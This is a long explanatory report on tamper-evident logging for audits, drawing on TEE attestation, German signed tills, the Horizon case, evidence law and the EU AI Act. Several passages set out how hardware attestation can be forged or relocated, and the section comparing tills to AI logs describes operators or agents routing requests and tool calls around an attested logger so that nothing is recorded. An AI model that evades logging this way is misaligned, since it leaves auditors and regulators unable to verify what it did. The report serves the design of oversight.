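*Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for certifying secret software, recommends that a neutral third party host the protected hardware. A developer who hosts it could forge certificates, and a malicious host could steal the developer's secrets. The paper suggests cloud companies, because they keep their servers in guarded buildings, often at undisclosed locations. This works for an AI operator that rents its servers from an unrelated company. Google DeepMind's pilot audit of Gemini, which ran on Google's own cloud, had no neutral host.

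The auditor also needs evidence that the server is in the cloud company's building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach write that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it at home and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Amazon and Microsoft sign evidence that ties a virtual machine to their own clouds, although Microsoft's hardware report mainly measures Microsoft's software rather than the customer's.

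*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies Intel's proposed remedy, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the attestation report with the one in the endorsement. If they match, the verifier gives the owner's name to the auditor, who decides whether that owner is acceptable. A forger with a key from a second-hand server would fail because no cloud company has endorsed that server.

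An endorsement helps only if the machine's owner is not the one under investigation. An AI company with its own data centre can truthfully endorse its own servers, but the auditor then learns only that the company under investigation holds the machine. Endorsements can also become outdated before they expire. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no direct way to withdraw a single one. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building and keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expires. Resetting the machine would give it a new identifier and make the old endorsements useless, but whoever took it would have no reason to do so.

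POE covers only Intel hardware and is still new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first release of a tool that extracts the identifiers endorsements need.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of machines it has verified as legitimate cloud hardware, so verification doesn't depend on the owner's word. Members inspect a machine in person or use other evidence of its location, and a majority must approve each new entry. According to the Ritual engineer, only the checks by human witnesses were working in 2026, and inspecting every processor by hand won't work for large fleets. Manual inspection might suit an auditor who cares about a few dozen servers.

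Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also describe DCEA, a design by Rezabek and others that links the TEE's report to a TPM in the same machine. Unlike POE, DCEA also checks the hypervisor, but it is more work to install. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM evidence alone.

The simplest remedy is a list of approved chips. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, any organisation can sign the identifiers of the Intel, AMD or Arm processors it manages. The verifier checks the signed identifier against the one in the attestation report. This check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The organisation can remove a machine from its list without waiting for the manufacturer. A forger can't use a key stolen from another chip to impersonate a listed machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its chip.

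An auditor could keep such a list for the operator's servers by recording each chip's identifier at installation. This would prevent the operator from forging reports with an unlisted server. The operator could still attack a listed one, so the auditor would also need to guard the servers with seals, cameras or unannounced inspections.

The blockchain companies targeted first have accepted this. Many of their networks had allowed anyone with a valid attestation report to join. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further entry requirements or added them.

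### Hardware from two makers

An operator could also run two loggers, one on an Intel server and one on an AMD server, and the auditor could demand matching entries from both. If each had a 0.05 chance of containing a false entry and the two were independent, the chance of false entries in both would be 0.05², or 0.0025. With a 0.95 chance of a true entry in each, the likelihood ratio would be

$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.05^2} = 361$$

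The two logs are not independent if both servers are in the operator's building, because TEE.fail works on both makers' processors. An operator prepared to steal a key from the Intel server would presumably steal the log key from the AMD server too, and the ratio would stay near that of a single log. The second maker helps more against a flaw like Milan's, which affects one company's chips. It also guards against a dishonest manufacturer. Sakurai notes that the maker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it, so the maker could sign false reports without going near the server.

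Using hardware from two makers at two unrelated hosts would be stronger, because a forger would have to defeat both sets of protections. The Ritual engineer points out that each additional host makes tampering easier to detect but is also another place where secrets can leak. To limit that risk for a log, the second host could store only hashes of the requests and answers.

The customer's software would have to send those hashes directly to the second host. If the operator's web server supplied both loggers, it could give them the same altered request, and both would record the same false entry.

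## Signed cash registers in Germany: hardware logs required by law

Germany has required hardware-signed logs on electronic tills since 2020. Shops and restaurants must connect each till to a certified device called a TSE (technische Sicherheitseinrichtung, or technical security device), which numbers and signs a record of every sale. Unlike a TEE, a TSE protects the records but does not run the till's own program. The owner has physical control of the till and pays less tax if sales are missing from the log, so the system has to resist tampering by the owner.

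### Sales that disappeared after closing time

A till without a TSE keeps a software log. Suppose a café takes €1,200 in a day. After closing, the owner runs a program that deletes €300 of cash sales and renumbers the rest, then takes €300 out of the drawer. The log and the cash now both total €900, and a tax auditor finds no gap.

The German law-journal article *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung* lists the methods of manipulating till records that the government described when it proposed the law. They included cancelling sales without documenting the cancellation, and using hidden functions built into the till ("phantomware") or separate programs ("zappers").

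Parliament responded in December 2016 by adding section 146a to the Fiscal Code. The federal government's bill (Bundesregierung, 2016) required electronic tills to record each transaction individually, completely, correctly, promptly and in order. It also required a certified technical security device (TSE) to protect the till and its records. An ordinance, the Kassensicherungsverordnung, sets out what each record must contain, and the federal information security office, the BSI, writes the technical guidelines. According to BSI's *Certification of technical security devices*, manufacturers need two kinds of certificate, one showing that the device follows the common format and interfaces and one showing that it is secure.

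The duty began on 1 January 2020, but many businesses got more time. The till industry association DFKA (2020) listed the conditions that several states set for an extension. A business had to have a binding order for the equipment by the end of September 2020, or by the end of August in Lower Saxony, or show that it planned to use a cloud TSE that was not yet certified. With a cloud TSE, a provider runs the signing module elsewhere, so the shop owner doesn't have custody of it. Other TSEs are USB sticks or memory cards that plug into the till.

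### One coffee, two signatures

A customer orders coffee and cake for €8.50. With invented numbers, the sale goes as follows:

1. The cashier enters the order, and the till immediately opens a transaction with the TSE.
2. The TSE assigns the next transaction number, 5127, and records the start time. It raises its signature counter to 10,310 and signs this opening record.
3. The customer pays in cash. The till sends the TSE the type of transaction, the amounts and the payment method.
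4. The TSE adds the end time, raises the signature counter to 10,311 and signs the completed record.
5. The till prints a receipt with the times, the transaction number, the signature counter, the serial number and the signature, which German law calls the check value.

The software company CGM separates the amount and payment method, which come from the till, from the transaction number, time and signature counter, which the TSE adds and the owner can't choose. If the customer walks away before paying, the record must show when the transaction was broken off, and number 5127 is not reused.

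The German government added the check value and signature counter to the printed receipt so that people could verify the receipt outside the business, as it explained in its draft of the change. A tax auditor can therefore check a receipt from a customer's expense claim without first visiting the business that issued it.

### How an omission shows

The ordinance requires transaction numbers that make gaps visible. An owner who deletes the coffee sale leaves a jump from 5126 to 5128, and can't renumber the later sales without invalidating their signatures.

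| What the owner does | What an inspector can find |
|---|---|
| Deletes one sale | A missing transaction number |
| Changes €8.50 to €3.50 | A signature that doesn't match, and a customer's receipt for €8.50 |
| Deletes the last sales of the day | Counters in the TSE that are higher than those in the last record |
| Uses a second till that the tax office doesn't know about | A receipt with an unregistered serial number |
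| Claims that the TSE was broken | An outage that the owner had to document, and receipts from that period |
| Takes the cash and enters nothing | No trace in the signed records |

If the inspector can read the TSE itself, its counters show whether the log has been shortened, as do the monotonic counters proposed for a protected logger.

If the owner destroys the TSE and hands over books that omit transaction 5127, the customer's receipt still proves that the sale took place. The owner can't know which customers kept their receipts, so every deletion is risky, even though most customers probably throw theirs away.

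Under section 146b of the Fiscal Code, inspectors can also arrive unannounced during business hours to examine the till records. They may first buy something without identifying themselves, then check whether the purchase is in the log. They can count the cash in the drawer and compare it with the recorded sales.

### The sale nobody enters

If the cashier puts the customer's €8.50 in the drawer without touching the till, the TSE receives nothing to sign. The transaction numbers still have no gaps, and every signature is valid. The signed log alone is therefore about equally likely whether the café recorded all its sales or left some out in this way, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

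Test purchases can improve on that. Suppose inspectors compare an honest café with one that leaves out a tenth of its sales at random. They make ten purchases and find all ten in the log. This would happen at the dishonest café with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the honest café is

$$\frac{1}{0.9^{10}} \approx 2.9$$

With 30 purchases, the ratio rises to about 24. These ratios apply only if the staff don't recognise the inspectors. A cashier who recognises them can enter their purchases properly and leave out the next customer's.

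The duty to hand over a receipt is meant to make this fraud harder, since the cashier can't print a valid receipt without entering the sale. Business associations oppose the duty. DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, argued in a joint statement that receipts are unnecessary because inspectors can already see all the till records and the sales entered there. But those records don't show sales that were never entered.

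The till's software can also manipulate sales data before it reaches the TSE, for example by holding back every tenth sale. In June 2026 Germany's finance ministry proposed making this a separate crime. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2026), a working draft, provided for up to five years in prison for using programs that alter recorded data or fail to pass data directly to the TSE. The bill before parliament in November instead provides for up to three years for commercial till manipulation, according to *Bundesregierung legt Gesetzentwurf zur digitalen Bonpflicht vor* (Hesse, 2026).

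An owner can also legally avoid the TSE by using an open cash drawer instead of an electronic till, because Section 146a regulates electronic tills but doesn't require anyone to have one. Germany has about 114,000 open drawers and 2.2 million tills, according to the June draft. The ministry says some owners of open drawers record their takings only by hand or not at all (beck-aktuell, *Maßnahme gegen Steuerhinterziehung*, 2026). The government plans to require businesses with a turnover above €100,000 to have an electronic till from 2028, unless they take less than €12,000 a year in cash.

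The same bill would replace compulsory paper receipts with digital ones. Under the June draft, the till was expected to display a QR code for the customer to scan, while the business or its service provider stored the receipt. If the customer doesn't scan the code, no outsider has a copy. The digital receipt would then be a weaker check on omission than a paper one, even though it contains the same signature.

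### When a device loses its certificate

A device can lose its certification before anyone shows that it is insecure. In July 2022 the BSI announced that the certificate for version 1 of a TSE made by cv cryptovision and sold by D-Trust would expire on 7 January 2023. The requirements for a follow-on certificate had not yet been met, according to RetailForce's *Expiry of the TSE certificate “Bundesdruckerei D-TRUST”*. This failure to renew doesn't show that anyone had broken the device or forged a record with it.

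The ministry told businesses to replace the device immediately, but it couldn't expect them to stop selling in the meantime. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Übergangsregelung für den Einsatz der TSE Version 1 der Firma cv cryptovision* (2022) let them keep using it until 31 July 2023 if they had bought and installed it before 7 July 2022. In March 2023 the ministry extended the deadline to 31 July 2024 and included later purchases. According to RetailForce's *Transitional regulation cv cryptovision TSE*, businesses that had notified their tax office would face no adverse consequences just because the certificate was missing. The distributor, D-Trust, offered exchanges as a goodwill gesture.

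For almost 19 months, businesses could lawfully produce tax records with an uncertified device. An auditor can still check the signature and counters on those records. But the device's protection of its signing key had not been certified, so the auditor has more reason to look for receipts and other outside evidence.

Austria has its own system of signed tills, which was affected by a security flaw called EUCLEAK. The flaw can allow someone with physical access to certain chips to extract their signing keys. Because of it, the French certification body declined to extend the certificate of a chip used in Austrian till cards. WKO's *Ablauf der Bescheinigung für RKSV Signaturkarten* (2025), a notice from the Austrian chamber of commerce dated 12 May, told the industry that businesses had to replace the cards before 7 June. Businesses also had to take the old card out of service and register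 the new one with the tax authorities.

In principle, an owner who extracted a key could sign false sales records. Replacing the cards protects future records, but an auditor still needs a receipt or another outside copy to check a sale signed earlier with a vulnerable card.

The level of scrutiny matters too. In 2023 the BSI certified the software that manages transactions in cryptovision's version 2.0 at EAL 2, the second-lowest of seven levels in an international scheme for security testing (BSI, 2023). The cryptographic component needs its own certificate. An auditor therefore learns little from the word "certified" without knowing which part the evaluators examined and against what kind of attacker.

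### The effect on tax fraud

The ministry's June draft claims that TSEs significantly increase the risk of detection, but its general reasoning gives no figure for how much fraud has fallen since 2020. It states that courts imposed fines or prison sentences in an average of 5,769 tax cases a year from 2022 to 2024, but that number covers all tax crimes, so it can't isolate the effect of signed tills.

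A fall in deleted sales would be hard to interpret, because some owners may have become honest while others may have stopped entering cash sales. The ministry's concern about open drawers fits the second explanation but doesn't prove that fraud shifted to unrecorded sales. The draft provides for an evaluation of the new till requirement and receipt rules five years after they take effect, including their costs and their effect on tax evasion.

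The German system shows that signed logs can work on a large scale at low cost. The draft gives an annual fee of €93 per TSE, and its estimate is based on two or three tills sharing each TSE and about 8 billion purchases a year. With 2.5 tills per TSE, this comes to roughly 880,000 TSEs and €82 million a year, or about one cent per sale. The estimate excludes the cost of the tills and of inspecting them.

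### From the till to the AI log

An AI operator who routes a request around the attested logger, or an agent that makes a tool call without going through an attested gateway, leaves no entry in the log, like a cashier who puts cash in the drawer without ringing up the sale.

Like the café owner, the AI operator controls the machine and may benefit if a record disappears. Counters and signed receipts can expose the deletion in both cases. An auditor could also make the equivalent of test purchases by sending ordinary-looking requests and checking that each one appears in the log. Thirty requests cost much less than thirty visits to a café, but the operator must not be able to recognise them.

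Receipts depend on customers wanting them, and a diner who gets a discount for paying cash may be happy to leave without one. Likewise, a user who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to insist on a record of the request, and an operator who wants to keep that user has no reason to create one. The log could then be missing the entries that matter most to an investigator.

A sale is also much simpler than an agent's work. It has an amount, a time and a payment method, and the customer can easily check the total. An agent may read a hundred files, call several tools and retry a failed step before it answers. Somebody has to decide which of these events need a number, and many of them have no customer to hold a receipt. Even a customer with a valid receipt for request 8841 can't tell from the answer whether the safety filter ran.

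Tax auditors can also compare the log with physical quantities. A pizzeria that buys enough flour for 1,000 pizzas and records 600 sales has to explain the difference. An AI auditor could compare the number of logged requests with the operator's GPU use, but one long request can need as much computing as hundreds of short ones, so a few missing entries would not stand out.

Certification would be the hardest part of the German system to transfer to AI. A TSE does the same small job for years, and certifiers don't have to examine the rest of the till's software. A similar device could number and sign AI log entries cheaply, but it would accept an entry such as "model 4.1, filter passed" from any software the operator connected to it. To support such an entry, the certified part would have to include the code that loads the model and runs the filter, and certifiers would have to re-examine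 that code whenever the operator changed it.

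## Machine records in law: the Post Office Horizon case, US evidence rules and the EU AI Act

German law specifies the device that must sign a till's records, but most courts and regulators have to work with whatever log a company keeps. English courts convicted hundreds of people on such records before a judge found that the software that produced them was faulty.

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

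Sub-postmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. From 2000 they had to keep their branch accounts on Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supported. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and compared it with the total in Horizon. The Post Office treated any shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. *Technology in disputes* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Parliament quashed convictions by statute in 2024, an unusual step.

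The Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village, shows how a shortfall could arise without theft. In 2015 a sub-postmaster moved £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The screen didn't clear when the sub-postmaster pressed Enter, so they pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 where £8,000 had arrived, a shortfall of £24,000.

Mr Justice Fraser examined Horizon in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a High Court case brought by 555 sub-postmasters. The Post Office denied that Horizon was to blame and counterclaimed for damages, including for fraud, according to the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). It had answered complaints for years by asserting that the system was "robust", according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).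 Fraser found that the first version, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its online replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs. He also found that both versions could produce false shortfalls.

The Post Office had also told sub-postmasters that nobody else could change their accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction through the branch's counter, so that it looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered it.

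Fujitsu kept a fuller audit record of activity at each counter, but the Post Office had to request extracts from it, and its contract limited how many it could get without paying more. Prosecutors often proceeded without them. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it and repeatedly noted that there was no indication anyone had obtained this data. An expert looking at the full record of the Dalmellington transfer would have seen four identical deliveries in quick succession, a strong hint of a software fault that is not visible in the branch total of £32,000.

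### The presumption that a computer worked

English law made these records hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that courts instead presume the computer had worked unless there was explicit evidence to the contrary, according to Computer Weekly. The change took effect in 2000, the year Horizon reached every branch.

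A defendant can rebut the presumption, but needs evidence of a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence sub-postmasters needed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* discusses the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, whose lawyers repeatedly asked for material about problems with Horizon and did not get all of it. The jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison although she was pregnant. The article argues that the presumption was always questionable because it rested on the Law Commission's mistaken assumption that most computer errors are easy to spot or come from bad data entry. Horizon's Dalmellington bug, however, was a software error that looked like missing money.

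The Ministry of Justice began to review the presumption in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence covering England and Wales. BCS, the professional body for computing, responded that the presumption was increasingly unfit for use, according to Computer Weekly. Stephen Mason, a former barrister who had campaigned for reform for years, wanted a code of practice for judges and lawyers that people with technical knowledge would keep up to date. Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, proposed three tiers of scrutiny for different kinds of software evidence and warned that reform would need money for training.

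The review had not changed the law by the autumn of 2026. In September the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no government response. The government that issued the call had left office. A defendant in England therefore still has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer worked.

Any reform may also be narrow. The ministry wanted to cover evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, according to *Call for evidence* (2025), a notice from the Expert Witness Institute (EWI). In the log entry for request 8841, the logger captured the customer's text, and a program generated the result "pass" by classifying that text. A court would have to apply the presumption to the text and a stricter rule to the result. The distinction can also hide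 a fault, because Horizon's four deliveries would look like captured keystrokes to anyone who didn't know about the bug.

### What a signature would have caught

If each Horizon counter had contained a protected chip that signed every transaction, Fujitsu staff who later changed a figure in the central database would have invalidated the transaction's signature. An expert comparing the signed record with the changed one could then have shown that somebody had altered the account after the transaction left the branch.

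A transaction that support staff inserted through the counter would have been harder to detect, because the counter's chip would have signed it in the same way as the sub-postmaster's own transactions. To tell them apart, the system would have needed something that Fujitsu could not operate remotely, such as a card that the sub-postmaster had to insert to approve each entry.

The chip would also have signed all four Dalmellington delivery records, and each signature would have been valid because the counter software did produce those records. A prosecutor could have presented the records as tamper-proof, and a jury might have found them more convincing than an ordinary printout.

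The benefit of hardware signatures depends on how many false shortfalls came from each cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year 12 sub-postmasters steal money, software bugs create false shortfalls at 11 other branches, and an undisclosed remote edit creates one at another. The Post Office sees 24 shortfalls, and half of the sub-postmasters at those branches are innocent. Hardware signatures expose the remote edit, which leaves 23 suspects, 11 of them (48%) innocent. If remote edits had caused 11 of the false shortfalls and bugs only one, signatures would have cleared 11 of the 12 innocent people.

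An attestation report could have helped with the bugs by identifying the exact software version at each branch. Fujitsu kept a list of known errors, which the Post Office was reluctant to disclose to the claimants in *Bates*. A defendant with a signed measurement of the software could have asked which errors Fujitsu had recorded in that version, whether before or after the date of the shortfall. The measurement would have been useful only if the court then ordered Fujitsu to answer.

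Sub-postmasters would also have needed access to the log itself. Fujitsu kept an audit record that could have supported some of their defences, but the Post Office decided whether to request it, and signing the record would not have given them a copy. If the system had left signed receipts in the branch, as German tills give them to customers, sub-postmasters would have held some of the evidence themselves.

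### Authenticity in American courts

American federal courts have no direct equivalent of the English presumption. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. This requirement, called authentication, is easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't establish that the contents are true.

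Rule 901(b)(9) describes one way to meet the threshold for machine output: evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". An engineer might testify about how a logger receives, numbers and signs events. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace the live witness for records that an electronic process generates (Rule 902(13)) and for copies of electronic data (Rule 902(14)). A Rule 902(14) certificate usually states that the copy and the original have the same hash.

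| Rule | What the party has to show | What a hardware-signed log can contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The system produces an accurate result | Evidence of which logging program the server loaded | Whether that program records events correctly |
| 902(13) | The same, by certificate | An attestation report on which the certifier can rely | Reliability and hearsay |
| 902(14) | The copy matches the original | A signed hash of the log | Whether the original was true |
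| 702 | An expert's methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably | A record of the code and model involved | The error rate of the model or filter |

The words "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) make it harder to separate authenticity from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. In one, a Mississippi court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another, a New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. An operator who certifies only that its log has a valid signature could meet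 the same objection, so the certificate should also explain what the measured code does.

Parties rarely use the rule. The party offering the evidence relied on it in only two of the 19 cases, and 13 opinions mentioned the older method of calling a witness with knowledge. The evidence included phone data, emails, bank records, GPS data and an Apple AirTag. None of the opinions concerned a TEE attestation report. A survey of one rule could miss a decision made under another, but no court ruling on TEE attestation has been found, so the first judge to consider such a report will probably have to reason from cases about phones and trackers.

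### Hearsay and the missing witness

Even if a log passes the authenticity test, the other side may still object that it is hearsay. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that a person made outside the trial, offered as proof of what it asserts. The usual reason to exclude it is that the other side can't cross-examine that person.

Federal appeal courts have generally treated output that a machine produces by itself as not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), which involved a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates, the Ninth Circuit held that a marker placed automatically by the program was not hearsay because no person had made the statement. The court said that concerns about the machine's accuracy should be addressed under the rules on authentication.

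On that reasoning, an automatic "pass" from a safety filter is probably not hearsay. But AI logs often mix machine output with human statements. If an employee types "customer confirmed the payment by telephone" into the same log, the note is still the employee's statement, even if a TEE later signs it. A party would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for records that a business keeps routinely. A judge can refuse that exception if the circumstances suggest the record is untrustworthy. The customer's prompt needs a separate analysis, since a person wrote it.

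The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, doubts that hearsay law can deal with AI, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School disagrees in a forthcoming article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. In the abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer can report the output faithfully without knowing anything about how the model reached it. A hardware-signed log would make it easier to prove that the officer reported the output faithfully, but the jury would still have nobody to question about the accusation.

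### Rule 707 stalls

The committee tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule was too broad. Others told the committee to wait for a real problem to appear, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem was already occurring in criminal cases.

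In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal and decided not to send it forward. The new draft covers only evidence produced by AI. It would require advance notice to the other side and ordinarily an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A log with protected counters and an outside anchor would help with all of these except reproducing the output.

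The rule would cover an entry in an AI log only if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. Suppose the operator offers the entry for request 8841 to prove that the filter returned "pass". A technician could testify to that from observation, so the rule would probably not apply. If the operator instead offers the entry to prove that the request was harmless, it is offering the filter's classification as an opinion and would have to show that the filter classifies requests reliably.

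The draft's note states that a certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough, because it establishes authenticity but not reliability. The standards of proof also differ. To establish authenticity, a party needs enough proof for a reasonable jury to find in its favour, but it must persuade the judge that the evidence is more likely than not reliable.

In June, the larger committee that oversees federal rules agreed to hold the proposal for further study. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Even if work resumes, the new version would need another round of public comment, and the Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest possible start in December 2029.

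A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present some evidence of fabrication. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee discussed the subject with technical experts in October and that the text remains an unapproved working draft. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested a list of warning signs. It includes inconsistent time stamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody, all of which an auditor would also look for in a log.

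The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would help less against a forged AI log than its subject suggests. An operator can invent thousands of entries with a short conventional program, and the ordinary low threshold would still apply if someone challenged them. Judges have also seen few deepfake disputes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

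### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates logs before any dispute arises. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness and for selecting job applicants. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications will therefore have to keep logs. An ordinary chat assistant is usually not high-risk, so the Act would not require its operator to log request 8841.

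The Act splits the operator's role between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. If a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 12 requires the provider to build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor how the system operates. The article leaves most of the detail to the provider and specifies what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Logs from these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led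 to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the input for a search without a match.

The EU AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If six months is the only limit that applies, a company may delete an entry from 3 March in early September. An applicant who complains in October may then find that the record of the decision is gone, although the system's documentation still exists.

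None of these articles requires a hash chain, a digital signature or protected hardware. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A provider might decide that this calls for tamper-evident logs, but a provider or deployer that edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party.

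The Act relies on penalties to deter that kind of dishonesty. National authorities can demand a provider's logs, and a company that gives them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers carry larger fines. These fines deter false entries only if the company thinks somebody could discover them, and discovery is unlikely when the log is a plain text file on the company's own server.

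Two draft technical standards may add detail to the AI Act's logging rules. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The stated scope of ISO/IEC 24970 includes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, but does not mention tamper protection or hardware. Even a strict integrity requirement in a final standard would not make protected hardware compulsory, because providers may comply with the Act in other ways. Following a standard that the EU has formally recognised gives providers a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they comply unless they have evidence against it.

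These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies now designing systems have time to add attested logging before the duties begin, but no legal obligation to do so.

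Outside the AI Act, EU law gives some hardware signatures a special status. Under the eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures, a company can use a "qualified" electronic seal, which requires a certified device. Courts must presume that data with such a seal are intact and come from the organisation it identifies. A qualified time stamp carries a similar presumption about the date and time. An attestation report signed with an AMD or Intel key is neither a qualified seal nor a qualified time stamp. An operator could add a qualified time stamp to each published log hash, which would give a European court a legal as well as a technical reason to accept the date, but the court would not have to presume that the filter worked.

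### What judges and regulators gain

Attestation mainly helps a regulator because a program can check it across millions of entries. Article 12 is partly meant to reveal substantial modifications, and a change in the measurement or the model's hash shows when the system changed. The regulator can compare each hash with that of the version the provider documented and ask about any that don't match. Someone still has to judge whether a change is substantial, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the measured code changes the measurement.

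A hardware-signed log can narrow a dispute in court. Suppose the customer sues over request 8841 and the operator produces a log, an attestation report and a hash published in March. Certificates could establish that the court has an exact copy of the log and that a known program signed it. The parties could then focus on what that program did.

The court would still need several kinds of expert evidence. Someone has to explain how to verify the report, whether the chip's firmware had known weaknesses, and whether the operator could have forged the attestation with an extracted key. A person who has read the source code has to explain what makes the logger write "pass", including what happens when the filter crashes or times out. The court needs the filter's error rate if anyone relies on its verdict. To show that no entries are missing, a witness has to compare the log with records from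 outside it.

Testimony about who had custody of the server could decide a civil case, where a fact normally has to be shown to be more likely than not. Suppose a judge initially gives the operator's account a 10% chance of being true. With the same log and signatures, and the earlier invented figures, that chance would rise to 68%, or to only 27% if the server stood in the operator's own building.

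The experts should also be independent of the company that built the system. The Post Office relied on a Fujitsu engineer for expert evidence about Horizon in several prosecutions. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. A court hearing a dispute over an AI log could face the same problem if the only person who understands the measured code works for the operator. With access to that code, its list of known faults and the full log, the other side's expert could look for errors that signature checks would not detect.

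## Insurance: a rescinded cyber policy and cover for AI systems

Insurers rely on a company's description of its own safeguards. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, lost its cyber insurance in 2022 over one such description. Its president had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

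According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), the application stated that ICS used MFA for administrators' access. The insurer, Travelers, issued a policy starting on 4 April. In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Travelers alleged that its investigation then found MFA only on the firewall, the barrier between the company's network and the internet, and not on the server.

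Travelers sued on 6 July to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Its complaint, quoted by Health-ISAC (2022), a security network for health organisations, also asked the court to declare that Travelers owed nothing for the ransomware attack. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to void the policy from its inception, leaving ICS without cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own costs. Because ICS agreed, the court never had to decide whether the application was false.

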